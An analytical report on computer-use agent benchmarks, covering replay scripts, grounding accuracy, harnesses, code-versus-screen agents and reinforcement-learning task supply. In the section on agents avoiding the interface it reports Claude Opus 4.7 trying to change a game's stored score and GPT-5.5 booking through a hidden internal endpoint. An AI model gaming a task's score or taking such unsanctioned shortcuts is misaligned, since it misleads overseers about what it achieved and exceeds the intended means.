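In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) showed that a script can match a model's score on OSWorld from memory alone. They recorded successful runs by Claude Opus 4.6 and wrote a script of about one megabyte that repeated the same clicks and keystrokes without any input from the screen. The script scored 71.1% on OSWorld, against 70.6% for the model. On their own benchmark, DigiWorld, which uses simulated phone apps and varies the data, the appearance and the starting screen, the same approach scored 6.9%, against 45.7% for the model.

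If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Anyone who records one success can replay it as long as the task doesn't change. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of producing a usable recording within ten attempts.

This experiment shows that an agent can get a high OSWorld score without being able to read a screen, but not that commercial models got their scores that way. Epoch AI noted that a model with internet access could download the reference files, but knew of no case in which one had. Tuning to the benchmark is probably the more common problem, and it needn't involve cheating. A team that checks its score on the same 361 tasks after every change will tend to keep the changes that suit those tasks, including the programs they use and the way their checkers score results.

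A recent result fits this explanation. In *CUA-Master*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small model (27 billion parameters) on tasks drawn from online tutorial videos. It scored 80.2% on OSWorld-Verified, only three points behind Claude Opus 5. On OSWorld 2.0 it averaged 36.9% with partial credit included, while Claude Opus 5 scored 68.3% on partial completion. This 31-point gap is weak evidence of tuning, however, because a small model may simply do worse on workflows that take hours. A better test would keep OSWorld's tasks but change the file names, numbers and window layouts. The drop in each agent's score would show how much that score depended on familiarity with the originals.

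Points gained by memorising a benchmark's tasks are worse for a forecast than an ordinary one-time gain such as more accurate clicking. Accurate clicking still helps an agent on the next test and in a real office, but a memorised route through one particular spreadsheet doesn't.

### What further repairs could add

Repairs have little left to add to scores on the older test. At the current top scores of 86% to 90%, the audit's rates imply that repairs could recover 1.5 to 2.5 points. The gain could be larger if broken tasks make up a growing share of the remaining failures, but it can't exceed the 10 to 14 points still missing. Stricter checks on passes could remove as many points as the other repairs add. An allowance of two or three points is reasonable, though a net loss wouldn't be surprising.

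Scoring errors could hide more points on OSWorld 2.0. If 15.3% of its recorded failures were wrong too, Claude Opus 5's binary score would rise by about 10 points from its recorded 31.4%. Dong and colleagues didn't audit this test, however, and its error rate may differ. Its makers host their own copies of the websites, so outside redesigns can't cause errors, but each task has about 27 checkpoints, and a mistake at any of them can wrongly deny an agent its binary point. If each checkpoint independently rejected correct work just 1% of the time, a perfect agent would get credit for only 76% of the tasks. An agent with a recorded score of 41.7%, the figure for Claude Fable 5.1, would deserve about 55%.

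Published scores may already include some of the gain from repairs. Claude Opus 5 has two binary scores on OSWorld 2.0, 31.4% and 44.3%. If the revised release of 8 August caused the difference, repairs added about 13 points to that model's score, more than its 10.8-point lead over Claude Opus 4.8 in the most comparable pair of runs. Until someone runs the same agent on both releases, a trend line for OSWorld 2.0 should use scores from only one of them.

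## Finding and clicking the right place on the screen

Gains from more accurate clicking can also run out. In 2024, missed clicks were the most common error in a sample of failed OSWorld runs. By 2026, the leading agents failed mostly for other reasons, although they still miss some small controls in professional software.

### From a description to a pair of coordinates

A grounding model takes a screenshot and a description of a target and returns one point (x, y) on the image. The description may cover what the target looks like or what it does. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), which presents a family of computer-use models from a Shanghai company, gives the example of locating the zoom tool. Grounding tests usually count the point as correct if it falls inside a box that marks the target.

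Clicking the right place depends partly on converting coordinates correctly. A 4K screenshot is 3,840 pixels wide, but a model may give its answer as if the longer side were about 1,024 pixels. It would then place a button 3,000 pixels from the left edge at 800, and the software running the model has to scale that number back up. In early runs for *GUI-Primitives* (2026), the test software didn't do this, which spoiled 1,297 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 1,581 answers and about 1,500 of GPT-5's. Correcting the software removed the error, an unusually clear example of a one-time gain.

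Small targets are harder to find. At that reduced scale, a 24-pixel toolbar icon is about six pixels wide. The model in *Seg2Click* (2026) found 94.1% of targets on ScreenSpot-v2, which uses ordinary phone, web and desktop screens, but only 55.2% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which uses high-resolution screenshots of professional programs. Those programs include Photoshop, Premiere and Android Studio, according to the *ScreenSpot-Pro Leaderboard*.

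Agents also miss unfamiliar icons, because a small picture of a box with an arrow may be harder to interpret than a button marked "Export". In *AutoGUIWorld* (2026), a model found 41.2% of text targets on ScreenSpot-Pro but only 16.2% of icons. Training raised these figures to 72.0% and 32.9%, widening the gap from 25.0 to 39.1 percentage points.

In *ConClick*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten fairly small grounding models on five datasets and found that wrong clicks mostly came from choosing the wrong element, such as "Pay now" when the user wanted to review an invoice. About 74–88% of wrong clicks hit some other element, whereas random clicks would have done so only 23–39% of the time. Most of the models' clicks on other elements landed well away from the target, and different models often picked the same wrong element.

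Larger models also make this kind of mistake. In *GUI-Primitives* tasks that required clicking an element next to a named one, 28% of Claude Opus 4.7's failures were clicks on the named element itself.

### What the 75% figure measured

The best-known analysis of why these agents fail is in the original OSWorld paper. Xie and colleagues examined 550 failed examples from agents based on GPT-4V, then OpenAI's image-reading model, and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75%. The agents often wrote sensible plans and then clicked in the wrong place. On a Nike shopping page, one agent meant to open a product category but clicked the favourites button instead, and couldn't get back.

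Another agent had to darken a photo in the image editor GIMP. It opened the correct menu, "Colors", and estimated the position of the brightness option by assuming that menu items were 28 pixels apart. Its click opened the wrong dialog, so it cancelled and tried again, but opened another wrong one. Xie and colleagues present this as a case of missing software knowledge, but the agent had named the right menu and option in its notes, so the classification of such failures depends a good deal on who makes it.

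The 75% figure also counts every failure that contained a bad click, including failures that would have happened anyway. Another experiment in the same paper gives an idea of how many would have. Xie and colleagues gave some agents both screenshots and the accessibility tree, which includes each element's position and size. If bad clicks alone had caused three quarters of GPT-4V's failures, accurate positions should have lifted its score from 5.3% to about 76%, but it rose only to 12.2%. GPT-4o gained about as much, and Gemini Pro 1.5 gained nothing.

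The tree was long and cluttered, so perfect clicking might have helped more than this. But many of these agents would still have failed, because they didn't know the software or got lost after a mistake. Accurate clicking became more valuable later, once models could plan the rest of the task.

### Training models to click

The most direct way to improve clicking accuracy is to train a model on screenshots with labelled elements. Each example contains a screenshot, a description of an element and the element's correct position. NorthCUA also used software manuals to explain what a control does when its appearance doesn't make that clear. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, which rewards the model whenever its click lands inside the target element's bounding box.

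A small amount of well-chosen training data can improve accuracy a lot. Zhang and colleagues collected 4,292 examples that paired the right element with a wrong one that existing models had clicked, and mixed them with an equal number of ordinary examples. Training on this set raised the score of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from Alibaba, from 54.7% to 66.0% on ScreenSpot-Pro. They then had the model enlarge promising parts of the screen, look again and compare its candidate clicks, which raised the score to 72.4%.

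Other developers split the work between two models. A general model decides what to do and writes an instruction such as "click the Export button", and a small specialist grounding model turns the instruction into coordinates. GTA1 with o3, the leader on OSWorld-Verified in July 2025, worked this way. More recent models can do both jobs. The NorthCUA models learn grounding early in training and then practise complete tasks.

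The table shows how scores on ScreenSpot-Pro have changed. Its figures come from *MHVF* (2026), which collects results from other papers, and from LLM Stats' *ScreenSpot Pro*, *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026) and *BiGrounder* (2026).

| System | Date of model or result | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's first computer-use version | Autumn 2024 | 17.1% | *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* |
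| OS-Atlas-7B, a specialist, with GPT-4o as planner | 2025 | 48.1% | *MHVF* |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 86.3% | LLM Stats |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B with zooming | By October 2026 | 80.1% | *MHVF* |
| GPT-5.5 with step-by-step cropping | By October 2026 | 87.9% | *MHVF* |
| SPARK, a method for inspecting parts of the screen | November 2026 | 75.9% | *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* |
| BiGrounder-4B | November 2026 | 66.6% | *BiGrounder* |

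These scores depend heavily on the set-up. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 31.7% in *AutoGUIWorld* and 64.5% in *BiGrounder*, so the table can't support a precise trend line.

Even so, the large jump came before 2026. GPT-5.5 scored only 1.6 points higher than GPT-5.2, and the sampling error on each score is close to one point. The best result on OSWorld-Verified rose from 72.6% to 90.2% between December 2025 and July 2026. If grounding had nearly levelled off before this rise began, most of the rise came from something other than better grounding. This inference is tentative because other companies' models may still have been catching up on clicking.

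### Why better aim stops paying

Suppose a task needs n correct clicks, each click lands with probability p, and the agent can't recover from a miss. The agent's chance of success is then at most pⁿ.

| Chance that each click lands | Task with 10 clicks | Task with 300 clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10.7% | about 0% |
| 95% | 59.9% | about 0% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 4.9% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 74.1% |

On the short task, raising click accuracy from 80% to 95% adds 49 points to the success rate, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds fewer than nine. The calculation shows much more room for improvement on the long task, but it underestimates success there because real agents see the result of a click in the next screenshot and can usually try again. A miss often adds a few steps instead of making the whole task fail.

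Grounding tests also have a scoring ceiling. Leading specialist models score 93–96% on ScreenSpot-v2, and some of the remaining clicks scored as misses actually work. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Click, Wrong Box*, carried out three models' clicks on two working websites. About one in five clicks outside the target box had the intended effect on a code-sharing site, and about one in three did in an online shop. A product's picture and title, for instance, often open the same page. The share was lower on ScreenSpot-v2, at 6.4% of the rejected clicks they could judge.

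### What leading agents get wrong in 2026

Dong and colleagues, whose audit found that benchmarks had wrongly marked some runs as failures, also classified the 122 genuine failures. They looked for the earliest mistake that made each run fail.

| Earliest decisive mistake | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Checking and feedback, such as repeating an action that has no effect | 48 | 39.3% |
| Planning, such as ignoring part of the instruction | 43 | 35.2% |
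| Execution, including grounding | 17 | 13.9% |
| Other or unclear | 14 | 11.5% |

Grounding alone caused nine of the failures, or 7.4%. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be between 4% and 13%. The 7.4% figure isn't comparable with the 75% from 2024, which counted every failure that included a bad click.

Grounding's share of failures may also be understated. The largest category, with 36 failures, covers agents that kept repeating an action although nothing changed. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". That agent hit its button, but others in this category may have missed theirs without noticing. The two language models that judged the runs agreed only moderately on the causes of failure. If half of the 36 cases began with a missed click, grounding's share would rise to 22%, still well below planning's share.

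*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test from the chip company NVIDIA, divides 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals and measures how often each type of action makes progress. Among commercial models, 83–92.5% of clicks made progress, a higher rate than for those models' actions overall. A click can land where the agent intended and still make no progress, because the agent may have chosen the wrong button. Wang and colleagues found that Claude and GPT-5.6 models rarely clicked the wrong coordinates.

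Two open models, MiniMax M3 and Kimi K3, made progress with only 39.0% and 41.9% of their clicks, respectively. MiniMax M3 failed to hit the "x" that closes a window, yet it scores 75.2% on the ordinary OSWorld, so a good OSWorld score is poor evidence that a model can click the right place. On OSWorld-Pro, MiniMax M3 completed 28.9% of tasks.

Dragging is still a weakness even for the leading models. Only 41.0% of Claude Opus 4.7's drags and mouse movements made progress. Its successor, Opus 4.8, reached 74.3% and improved its clicks from 86.3% to 92.5%. Yet the share of tasks it finished rose only from 76.7% to 77.7%, while the average number of steps fell by a third. The two models surely differ in other ways, but this is what one would expect if better aim now saves time more than it helps agents finish more tasks.

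A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made these step-by-step judgements, and it was much less reliable than people at recognising progress. The large gap between commercial models and MiniMax M3 is probably real despite these errors, but differences of a few points may not be.

### Agents that avoid the interface

Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) takes a different view of the high scores, arguing that agents have learned to get around the interface because they can't use it as well as people do. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 booked a hotel suite by reading the website's code, finding the internal address that accepts reservations and sending the booking there directly. It also used a Python script to combine two images in GIMP. In a task that involved playing a game, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to change the stored score to 150.

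These examples show that agents can complete a task without much clicking, but not why they chose the shortcut. Steelman Labs points to WebGames, a set of simple browser tasks on which people succeed more than 95% of the time and models lag far behind. But those tasks require quick reactions and motor control, whereas grounding tests use a still image. Claude Opus models also bypassed a website to buy a train ticket, even though roughly nine in ten of their clicks make progress on OSWorld-Pro. Poor clicking therefore can't be the whole explanation, and a direct request may have looked quicker.

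Steelman Labs is developing a separate control model for agents, so it has a commercial interest in the claim that larger general models are a dead end. The 20.6% completion rate it cites for OSWorld 2.0 is also out of date.

The company has a stronger case for software that can only be operated through its buttons. With Qwen3-VL, the SPARK method found 67.9% of icons in office programs but only 40.6% in computer-aided design (CAD) programs. It scored 44.7% on UI-Vision, another grounding test, compared with 75.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro. Even GPT-5.5 with cropping misses about one target in eight on ScreenSpot-Pro.

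Some models also do worse on unfamiliar desktops. Claude Sonnet 5 completed 82.1% of OSWorld-Pro's tasks with less common programs but 60.8% of those on unusual versions of Linux. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no such drop.

### How much is left

Agents have already made most of the gain available from better grounding on OSWorld-Verified. The best agents fail 10–14% of the tasks. If grounding errors cause 7.4% of those failures, perfect clicking would add about one percentage point, and even if they cause 22%, it would add no more than about three.

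Better clicking could raise scores more on OSWorld 2.0 because agents fail more often there. Claude Fable 5.1 has a binary score of 41.7%, so if the same two shares of failures come from clicking the wrong place, fixing them would add roughly four or 13 points. Nobody has measured the share on this test, but the abstract of *OSWorld2.0* attributes failures more to lost constraints and skipped checks than to basic control of the interface, so roughly four points is the better guess.

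Better grounding could still change what agents can do in professional software. OSWorld scores won't reflect much of that improvement, because the test mainly uses browsers, office programs and other everyday applications.

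## Harnesses, extra tools and code

Developers can also raise an agent's score by changing its harness. In 2025 this more than doubled o3's score on OSWorld-Verified. By mid-2026 harnesses were adding much less on that test, although they still helped on OSWorld 2.0.

### What a harness adds

The simplest harness only runs the loop of screenshots and actions, but many developers add a separate planner. *CoAct-1* (Song, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one model, the orchestrator, splits the task into subtasks and gives each one either to a programmer model, which writes and runs scripts in Python or Bash (a command language used on Linux), or to a model that clicks and types. Afterwards the orchestrator gets a summary and one screenshot instead of every step, so details don't crowd out the plan.

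Long tasks also produce more screenshots than a model can take in at once. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) presents a computer-use model from Alibaba's Qwen team and XLANG Lab, whose harness keeps at most 20 screenshots. When there are more, the harness replaces the ten oldest with a line of placeholder text but keeps the model's reasoning and actions from those steps.

Batching several actions into one turn also helps. In the *OSWORLD 2.0* runs, it raised Claude Opus 4.8's binary completion from 18.5% to 20.6% and its partial completion from 49.3% to 54.8%, while nearly halving the number of turns. A batch counts as one step, so an agent can do more before it reaches the step limit. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 597 tool calls per task with batching and 318 without.

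Other additions give the agent better feedback or new ways to control the computer. *Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents HCU, an interface from Microsoft Research that lets an agent use code, the accessibility tree, and screenshots with mouse and keyboard. The agent can send several actions at once, including a wait until, say, a certain box is ticked. HCU then returns a list of what changed, so the agent often doesn't need to look at the screen again. Before each click, HCU compares the current window layout with the last screenshot and blocks the click if the layout has changed.

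HCU comes with a one-page guide to its own tools. The guide cut the share of malformed calls from 17.4% to 1.4%. With it, GPT-5.4 needed about 15% fewer steps, though its OSWorld score rose by only 1.6 points.

### What o3 gained in 2025

With a limit of 100 steps, o3 scored 23.0% on its own, 53.1% inside GTA1 and 56.0% inside Agent S2.5. CoAct-1, which uses o3 as its orchestrator, reached 60.76% with 150 steps. XLANG Lab concluded that a good framework can greatly improve a reasoning model's performance, even if the model wasn't trained specifically for computer use.

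But these frameworks also added other models. One framework paired o3 with Jedi-7B, a small model that finds things on the screen, and scored 51.0%, which is 28 points above o3 alone and five points below Agent S2.5. A system whose main addition was better clicking therefore achieved most of the gain.

The results by type of task also suggest that o3 could already plan much of the work but couldn't click accurately. Song and colleagues list o3 at 17.2% on office tasks when it worked alone and 55.7% inside GTA1. On the 24 operating-system tasks, it scored 62.5% in both cases. CoAct-1 also scored 62.5% on these tasks with code alone, so most of them hardly need a mouse. Newer models can click accurately, so the part of the gain that came from better clicking won't come again.

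CoAct-1's score is even less a measure of o3 in a better harness. Here o3 only plans, while the smaller o4-mini writes the code and OpenAI's specialised computer-use model, which scores about 31% by itself, operates the screen. Song and colleagues tested the system with parts removed:

| Version of CoAct-1 | Score | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Code only | 35.7% | 1.1 |
| Screen only | 50.7% | 11.2 |
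| Both | 60.8% | 10.2 |

Adding code to the screen-only version raised the score by ten points. The harness worked well partly because it had a strong model as orchestrator, and the choice of that model mattered more than adding code. Replacing o3 with o4-mini in that role cut the score to 43.4%.

### Why the narrow gap of August 2026 is hard to interpret

By August 2026, Intelligence-Indeed Agent was the best framework on Yutori's copy of the official results, at 90.2%. Claude Fable 5, the best model without extra channels, scored 86.0%. This four-point gap is much smaller than o3's 33 points, but that may not mean harnesses have almost stopped mattering.

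The main model was fixed in the o3 comparison but not in this one, and the list doesn't show which model Intelligence-Indeed Agent uses. The harness adds more than four points if that model is weaker than Claude Fable 5, and less if it is stronger. The four-point gap also has a sampling error of about 2.4 points.

It is also hard to separate agents that use code from agents that don't. The framework has a separate channel for code, which Claude Fable 5 did not have, but any agent with a keyboard can open a terminal, a window for typing commands. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install Python packages for editing spreadsheets even though its harness had no code tool. In the *OSWORLD 2.0* runs, GPT-5.5 received only screenshots but spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct requests to other programs.

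Claude Sonnet 4.6 allows a fairer comparison. It scored 72.1% alone in March 2026 and 81.5% in May inside Pointer Agent, a framework that can write code. The 9.4-point gain is more than twice the gap at the top of the list.

### StateAct and the 31-billion-parameter model

StateAct, a harness that Salesforce published in July 2026, doesn't let the main agent use the mouse. Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) argue in *StateAct* that a screenshot doesn't show much of what a task depends on. A spreadsheet cell that shows 1,240 may contain a typed number or a formula, and some rows may be hidden. A short script can read and change the actual contents. Yang and colleagues use the term "program state" for the underlying files, databases and web-page structures.

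A task proceeds roughly like this:

1. The main agent looks for the place where the application stores its data, such as a calendar's database, and works on it with Bash, Python and a file editor.
2. If it finds no such route, or if the job is purely visual, it passes that part to a second agent with a mouse and keyboard. This happened in 28 of OSWorld 2.0's 108 tasks. Another agent handles websites, mostly by reading the page structure as text.
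3. The harness summarises old parts of the conversation when they get too long and shows the main agent its checklist again at every turn.
4. When the main agent declares the task finished, a separate checker inspects the computer. It knows the user's instruction but not what the agent did. In one task it found that the calendar held only 8 of the 14 events the user wanted, and sent the agent back to work.

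With Claude Opus 4.8 in every role, StateAct raised binary completion on OSWorld 2.0 from 20.6% to 26.9% and partial completion from 54.8% to 61.6%. The binary gain is about seven tasks, so chance may explain some of it. The drop in cost per task, from about $72 to $7.80, is clearer. On OSWorld-Verified, where tasks are short, binary completion rose only slightly, from 77.3% to 78.4%.

The announcement of *StateAct* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, reports a much more striking result. It credits StateAct with raising SFR-CUA, a model with 31 billion parameters, from 66.9 to 81.1 on OSWorld-Verified and from 7.6 to 43.2 on OSWorld 2.0. All four figures are partial scores. According to the paper, Claude Opus 4.8 remained the main agent in the runs behind the higher scores, and SFR-CUA handled only the mouse and keyboard work.

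The relevant baseline is therefore Claude Opus 4.8 alone, which had partial scores of 80.9 on the older test and 54.8 on OSWorld 2.0. With SFR-CUA, it did about as well on the older test but 11.6 points worse on OSWorld 2.0. This shows that a small model is good enough for occasional clicking on short tasks, but it isn't evidence that a harness can turn a weak model into a strong one.

Yang and colleagues also removed parts of StateAct to find out which ones mattered:

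| Version, with Claude Opus 4.8 | Binary | Partial |
|---|---|---|
| Full StateAct | 26.9% | 61.6% |
| Without the final checker | 23.1% | 57.5% |
| Without summaries and checklist | 21.3% | 58.7% |
| Main agent uses the mouse itself | 18.5% | 51.3% |
| Command line only, no other parts | 15.7% | 45.9% |
| Ordinary screenshot harness | 20.6% | 54.8% |

The agent did worse with only a command line than with ordinary screenshots, so it needed both code and some way to use the screen. The drops from removing each of the three parts separately add up to 17.3 partial points, more than twice the 6.8 points that the whole harness added, so the parts depend on one another.

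The final checker usually caught missing or unsaved files but often missed wrong answers. It approved 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it, usually because it read the same documents as the agent and misinterpreted them in the same way. Yang and colleagues attributed 38 of the 79 imperfect results to faulty reasoning. More software of this kind is unlikely to fix those errors, but a better model might.

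### Code in place of clicks

Many OSWorld tasks require little clicking. Epoch AI estimated that about 15% need only a terminal, such as installing an extension in a code editor, which takes a single command. In another 30%, scripts can replace much of the clicking. For example, one user wants every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet filled with the value above it. The agent has to find out which spreadsheet is open, but a few lines of Python can do the rest.

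Several papers from 2026 tested how well agents can do computer tasks through code or the command line instead of the screen. *Towards Universal Digital Agents* ran two commercial coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, on OSWorld-Verified without any special training or software for controlling the screen. *WeaveBench* compared command-line and screen-only versions of GPT-5.5 on OSWorld. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues built 440 tasks for *GUI vs. CLI*, with the same goals and marking for both kinds of agent. *OpenComputer* used 343 tasks that can be done through either the screen or the command line.

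| Test | Model | Screen | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards Universal Digital Agents* | GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 54.0%, or 71.8% after an audit |
| *Towards Universal Digital Agents* | Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.0% | 49.9%, or 68.5% after an audit |
| *WeaveBench*, on OSWorld | GPT-5.5 | 77.3% | 79.1% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Best agent of each kind | 59.1% | 48.2%, or 69.3% with more ready-made commands |
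| *OpenComputer* | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.0% | 67.2% |

GPT-5.5's command-line score on OSWorld tasks ranges from 54.0% to 79.1%, and differences in grading probably explain much of the gap. The lowest score comes from the original checkers, some of which look for a particular state on the screen. *WeaveBench* used a language model to judge whether the agent had done what the user wanted, and people reviewed its verdicts. The audit of Codex overturned about 39% of its recorded failures, more than twice the rate in Dong and colleagues' audit of OSWorld-Verified. OSWorld's official scores may therefore understate what agents can do with code.

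The audited coding agents still trail the screen-based ones by seven to ten points, but nobody audited the screen-based scores, which might also have risen with an audit. Zhou and colleagues' figure of 69.3% also needs caution, because they used the test's own checkers to guide which commands to add, and those commands may suit these tasks unusually well.

Code's advantage in speed is more consistent. *WeaveBench*'s command-line agent needed 14.3 turns per task, compared with 29.0 for the screen-only version. In *OpenComputer*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 141 seconds from the command line and 622 on the screen.

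Code alone is less likely to solve harder tasks. On *WeaveBench*'s own 114 tasks, no agent restricted to either the screen or the command line passed more than 3.5%, roughly a tenth of the pass rate for agents with both. *WeaveBench* ensures this by requiring both files and genuine screenshots as proof of the work, so the result can't show how often real jobs need both.

### When a command line lowers the score

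Extra tools can lower a model's score. The Qwen team gave Qwen-CUA access to Bash on MyPCBench, a test built around one fictional user's files, accounts and history. The model needed fewer turns on average, 49.1 instead of 63.6, but its score fell from 58.7 to 55.1. The older Qwen3.7's score fell further, from 51.6 to 41.8.

The team says this is because its models haven't yet learned when to switch between the screen and the command line. That is plausible, since Qwen-CUA learned computer use from screenshots, mouse and keyboard, without a command line. The *OSWORLD 2.0* runs weakly support this explanation, because the model that wavered most between approaches, MiniMax M3, also scored zero most often. But MiniMax M3 was a weaker model in general, which could explain both the wavering and the zero scores.

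In one *WeaveBench* failure, GPT-5.4 correctly edited a document from the command line and then opened it in LibreOffice, which still displayed an old copy. The agent concluded that its edit had failed, tried again, and overwrote the edited file with an outdated one. An agent that uses two channels has to determine which one is up to date. HCU's checks before each action prevent some such errors, and training with both channels may prevent more.

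### Do harness gains run out?

On OSWorld-Verified, models now do much of the work that harnesses used to do. In 2025, o3 needed another model to do its clicking. Current models plan, click and write code themselves, and GPT-5.5 batches its actions by default. Qwen-CUA-Max, a larger version of Qwen-CUA, reached 87.6% with only screenshots, mouse and keyboard, which is less than three points below the best framework's score.

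The table compares models in a simple harness and in a more elaborate one. The OSWorld 2.0 figures are for binary completion.

| Model | Test | Simple harness | Added harness | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | OSWorld-Verified | 23.0% | 56.0% (Agent S2.5) | 1.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | OSWorld-Verified | 72.1% | 81.5% (Pointer Agent) | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | OSWorld-Verified | 77.3% | 78.4% (StateAct) | 0.06 |
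| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | OSWorld 2.0 | 8.3% | 11.1% (StateAct) | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | OSWorld 2.0 | 20.6% | 26.9% (StateAct) | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5 | OSWorld 2.0 | 31.4% | 35.2% (HCU) | 0.17 |

The gains on OSWorld-Verified shrink even when measured in log-odds, so the approach to 100% isn't the only reason they shrink. However, the harnesses differ, and StateAct was designed for long tasks. Its gain for Claude Opus 4.8 was more than five times as large on OSWorld 2.0 as on OSWorld-Verified, which supports the view that harder tests contain new problems that harnesses can solve. The gains on OSWorld 2.0 are still small, between three and seven tasks out of 108.

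Developers also keep getting better results from models that haven't changed. Yutori lists scores for Claude Opus 4.5 in several frameworks, and they rose from 66.0% in December 2025 to 76.3% in April 2026. One-time gains like these could amount to a trend if they accumulated from one model to the next.

So far, harnesses mostly haven't made agents improve faster. Claude Opus 5 completed 31.4% of OSWorld 2.0 without StateAct, more than its predecessor did with it, and HCU then raised Claude Opus 5's score by a few points. Harnesses would speed up progress only if their lead over plain models kept growing. If the best harness always kept agents 0.3 in log-odds ahead, both groups would improve at the same rate, however many new harnesses developers invented. On OSWorld-Verified, the best framework's lead over the best plain model shrank from 0.68 in log-odds in August 2025 to 0.40 a year later,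 though these leads also compare different models.

Ideas from harnesses last when developers train models to plan, batch actions or write code. Those improvements then appear in the plain models' scores, so a forecaster who extends the trend in those scores would count them twice by adding them separately.

It therefore makes sense to project the plain models and add a single allowance for the harness. On OSWorld-Verified, that allowance can't be more than a few points. On OSWorld 2.0, the log-odds gains of 0.17 to 0.35 for the two Opus models would lift Claude Fable 5.1 from 41.7% to between 46% and 50%. The lower figure is the safer guess, because Anthropic's own harness may already provide some of the same help.

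## Reinforcement learning and the supply of practice tasks

Adding a planning step to a harness is a one-time gain, but developers can give a model more practice every year. Much of that practice is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a task on a virtual computer, a program checks the final state, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the choices that led to good results. This training may well keep raising computer-use scores, as long as developers can keep supplying tasks worth practising.

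### One training cycle

The *NorthCUA Technical Report* follows a practice task in the email program Thunderbird. The user wants to switch the folder list to "Tags" view, hide the "Get Messages" button and close the program so that it saves the settings. A training cycle for a task like this has five steps:

1. Developers build the environment. They install Thunderbird on a virtual machine, add the mail and settings the task needs, and save a copy so that every attempt starts from the same state.
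2. They write the instruction and a checker, which here reads Thunderbird's saved settings after the program closes.
3. The model makes a group of attempts, or rollouts, each on its own copy of the machine. The attempts differ because the model picks its next words and actions partly at random.
4. The checker gives each attempt a reward between 0 and 1 for the final state, whatever route the agent took.
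5. The training software compares the rewards within the group and adjusts the model, which then makes the next round of attempts.

In this case, five of the eight attempts succeeded. In one of the three failures, the agent removed the button by hiding the whole toolbar above the folder list. In a successful attempt, it opened the toolbar's menu and switched off only that button.

To turn such rewards into an update, the developers of Qwen-CUA calculate a group-relative advantage for each attempt:

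A_i = (r_i − r̄) / (σ + δ)

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i, r̄ is the group's average reward, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The advantage measures how many standard deviations an attempt's reward is above or below the average for the model's attempts at the same task. In the Thunderbird group, the average is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each success gets an advantage of +0.77 and each failure gets −1.29. Training makes the words and actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely.

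Every word and action in an attempt gets the same advantage, including the harmless ones. The two attempts described above began with the same five actions, which training encourages in one case and discourages in the other. These effects largely cancel out across the group, so the update mostly reflects the choices that differed. This works but needs many attempts, because a single reward at the end of a long task gives little information about which steps mattered.

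The formula also implies that a group teaches the model nothing if every attempt gets the same reward. All the advantages are then zero.

### Why a better agent needs harder tasks

*Qwen-CUA* (August 2026) shows how much practice material a developer may need. The team reports building about 40,000 checkable tasks and having access to nearly 100,000 virtual processors, enough to run tens of thousands of practice computers at once. Before each reinforcement-learning run, the current model tried every candidate task eight times, and the team kept only the tasks the model solved between one and seven times.

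If the model solves a task with probability p, the task passes this filter with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

| Model's success rate on the task | Chance that the task survives |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 80% | 83% |
| 95% | 34% |
| 99% | 8% |

When the model succeeds half the time on a set of tasks, almost all of the tasks are useful. Once training has raised its success rate to 95%, the filter discards about two thirds of them. Developers therefore have to replace their practice tasks with harder ones as the model improves.

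As a side effect, the filter discards any task whose checker always passes or always fails, which removes some of the worst faults. Tasks whose checkers sometimes accept bad work can still get through.

*SCALECUA* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more gradual rule, which weights each task by a running estimate of the model's success rate on it. The weight is highest at 50%, and a task at 95% gets a fifth of the maximum. A fifth of each batch is drawn at random from the remaining tasks, so the model keeps practicing them. The agent scored 68.7% on OSWorld with this rule and 63.7% without it.

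One way to make harder tasks is to join easy ones together. If a model succeeds at each part 95% of the time, and the parts are independent, it will complete a chain of 14 about 49% of the time. At 99% per part, a chain needs 69 parts to be about as hard. More reliable agents therefore need much longer practice tasks, which are slower to run and harder to check.

The Qwen team builds long workflows in phases and saves the state of the computer after each phase that passes its check. Lv and colleagues combine tasks the model has solved into longer ones. When the model fails a task, they find its first wrong step and turn the task's intermediate goals into easier tasks. Adding tasks made from the model's own attempts raised their model's score from 64.6% to 68.7%.

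Tasks that are far too hard need another approach. Suppose a task has three stages and the model passes each one 20% of the time. It finishes the whole task in 0.8% of attempts, or once in every 125 on average. If developers save the virtual machine whenever the model passes a stage and restart from there, they need about five attempts per stage, or 15 short attempts in all. The NorthCUA team uses this method for tasks such as building a greenhouse café in the 3D program Blender. The team also lets agents write down what they have learned. On one spreadsheet task, the first attempt produced a chart in the wrong colours. The team added the correct settings to the written guidance, and the next attempt passed all 26 checks.

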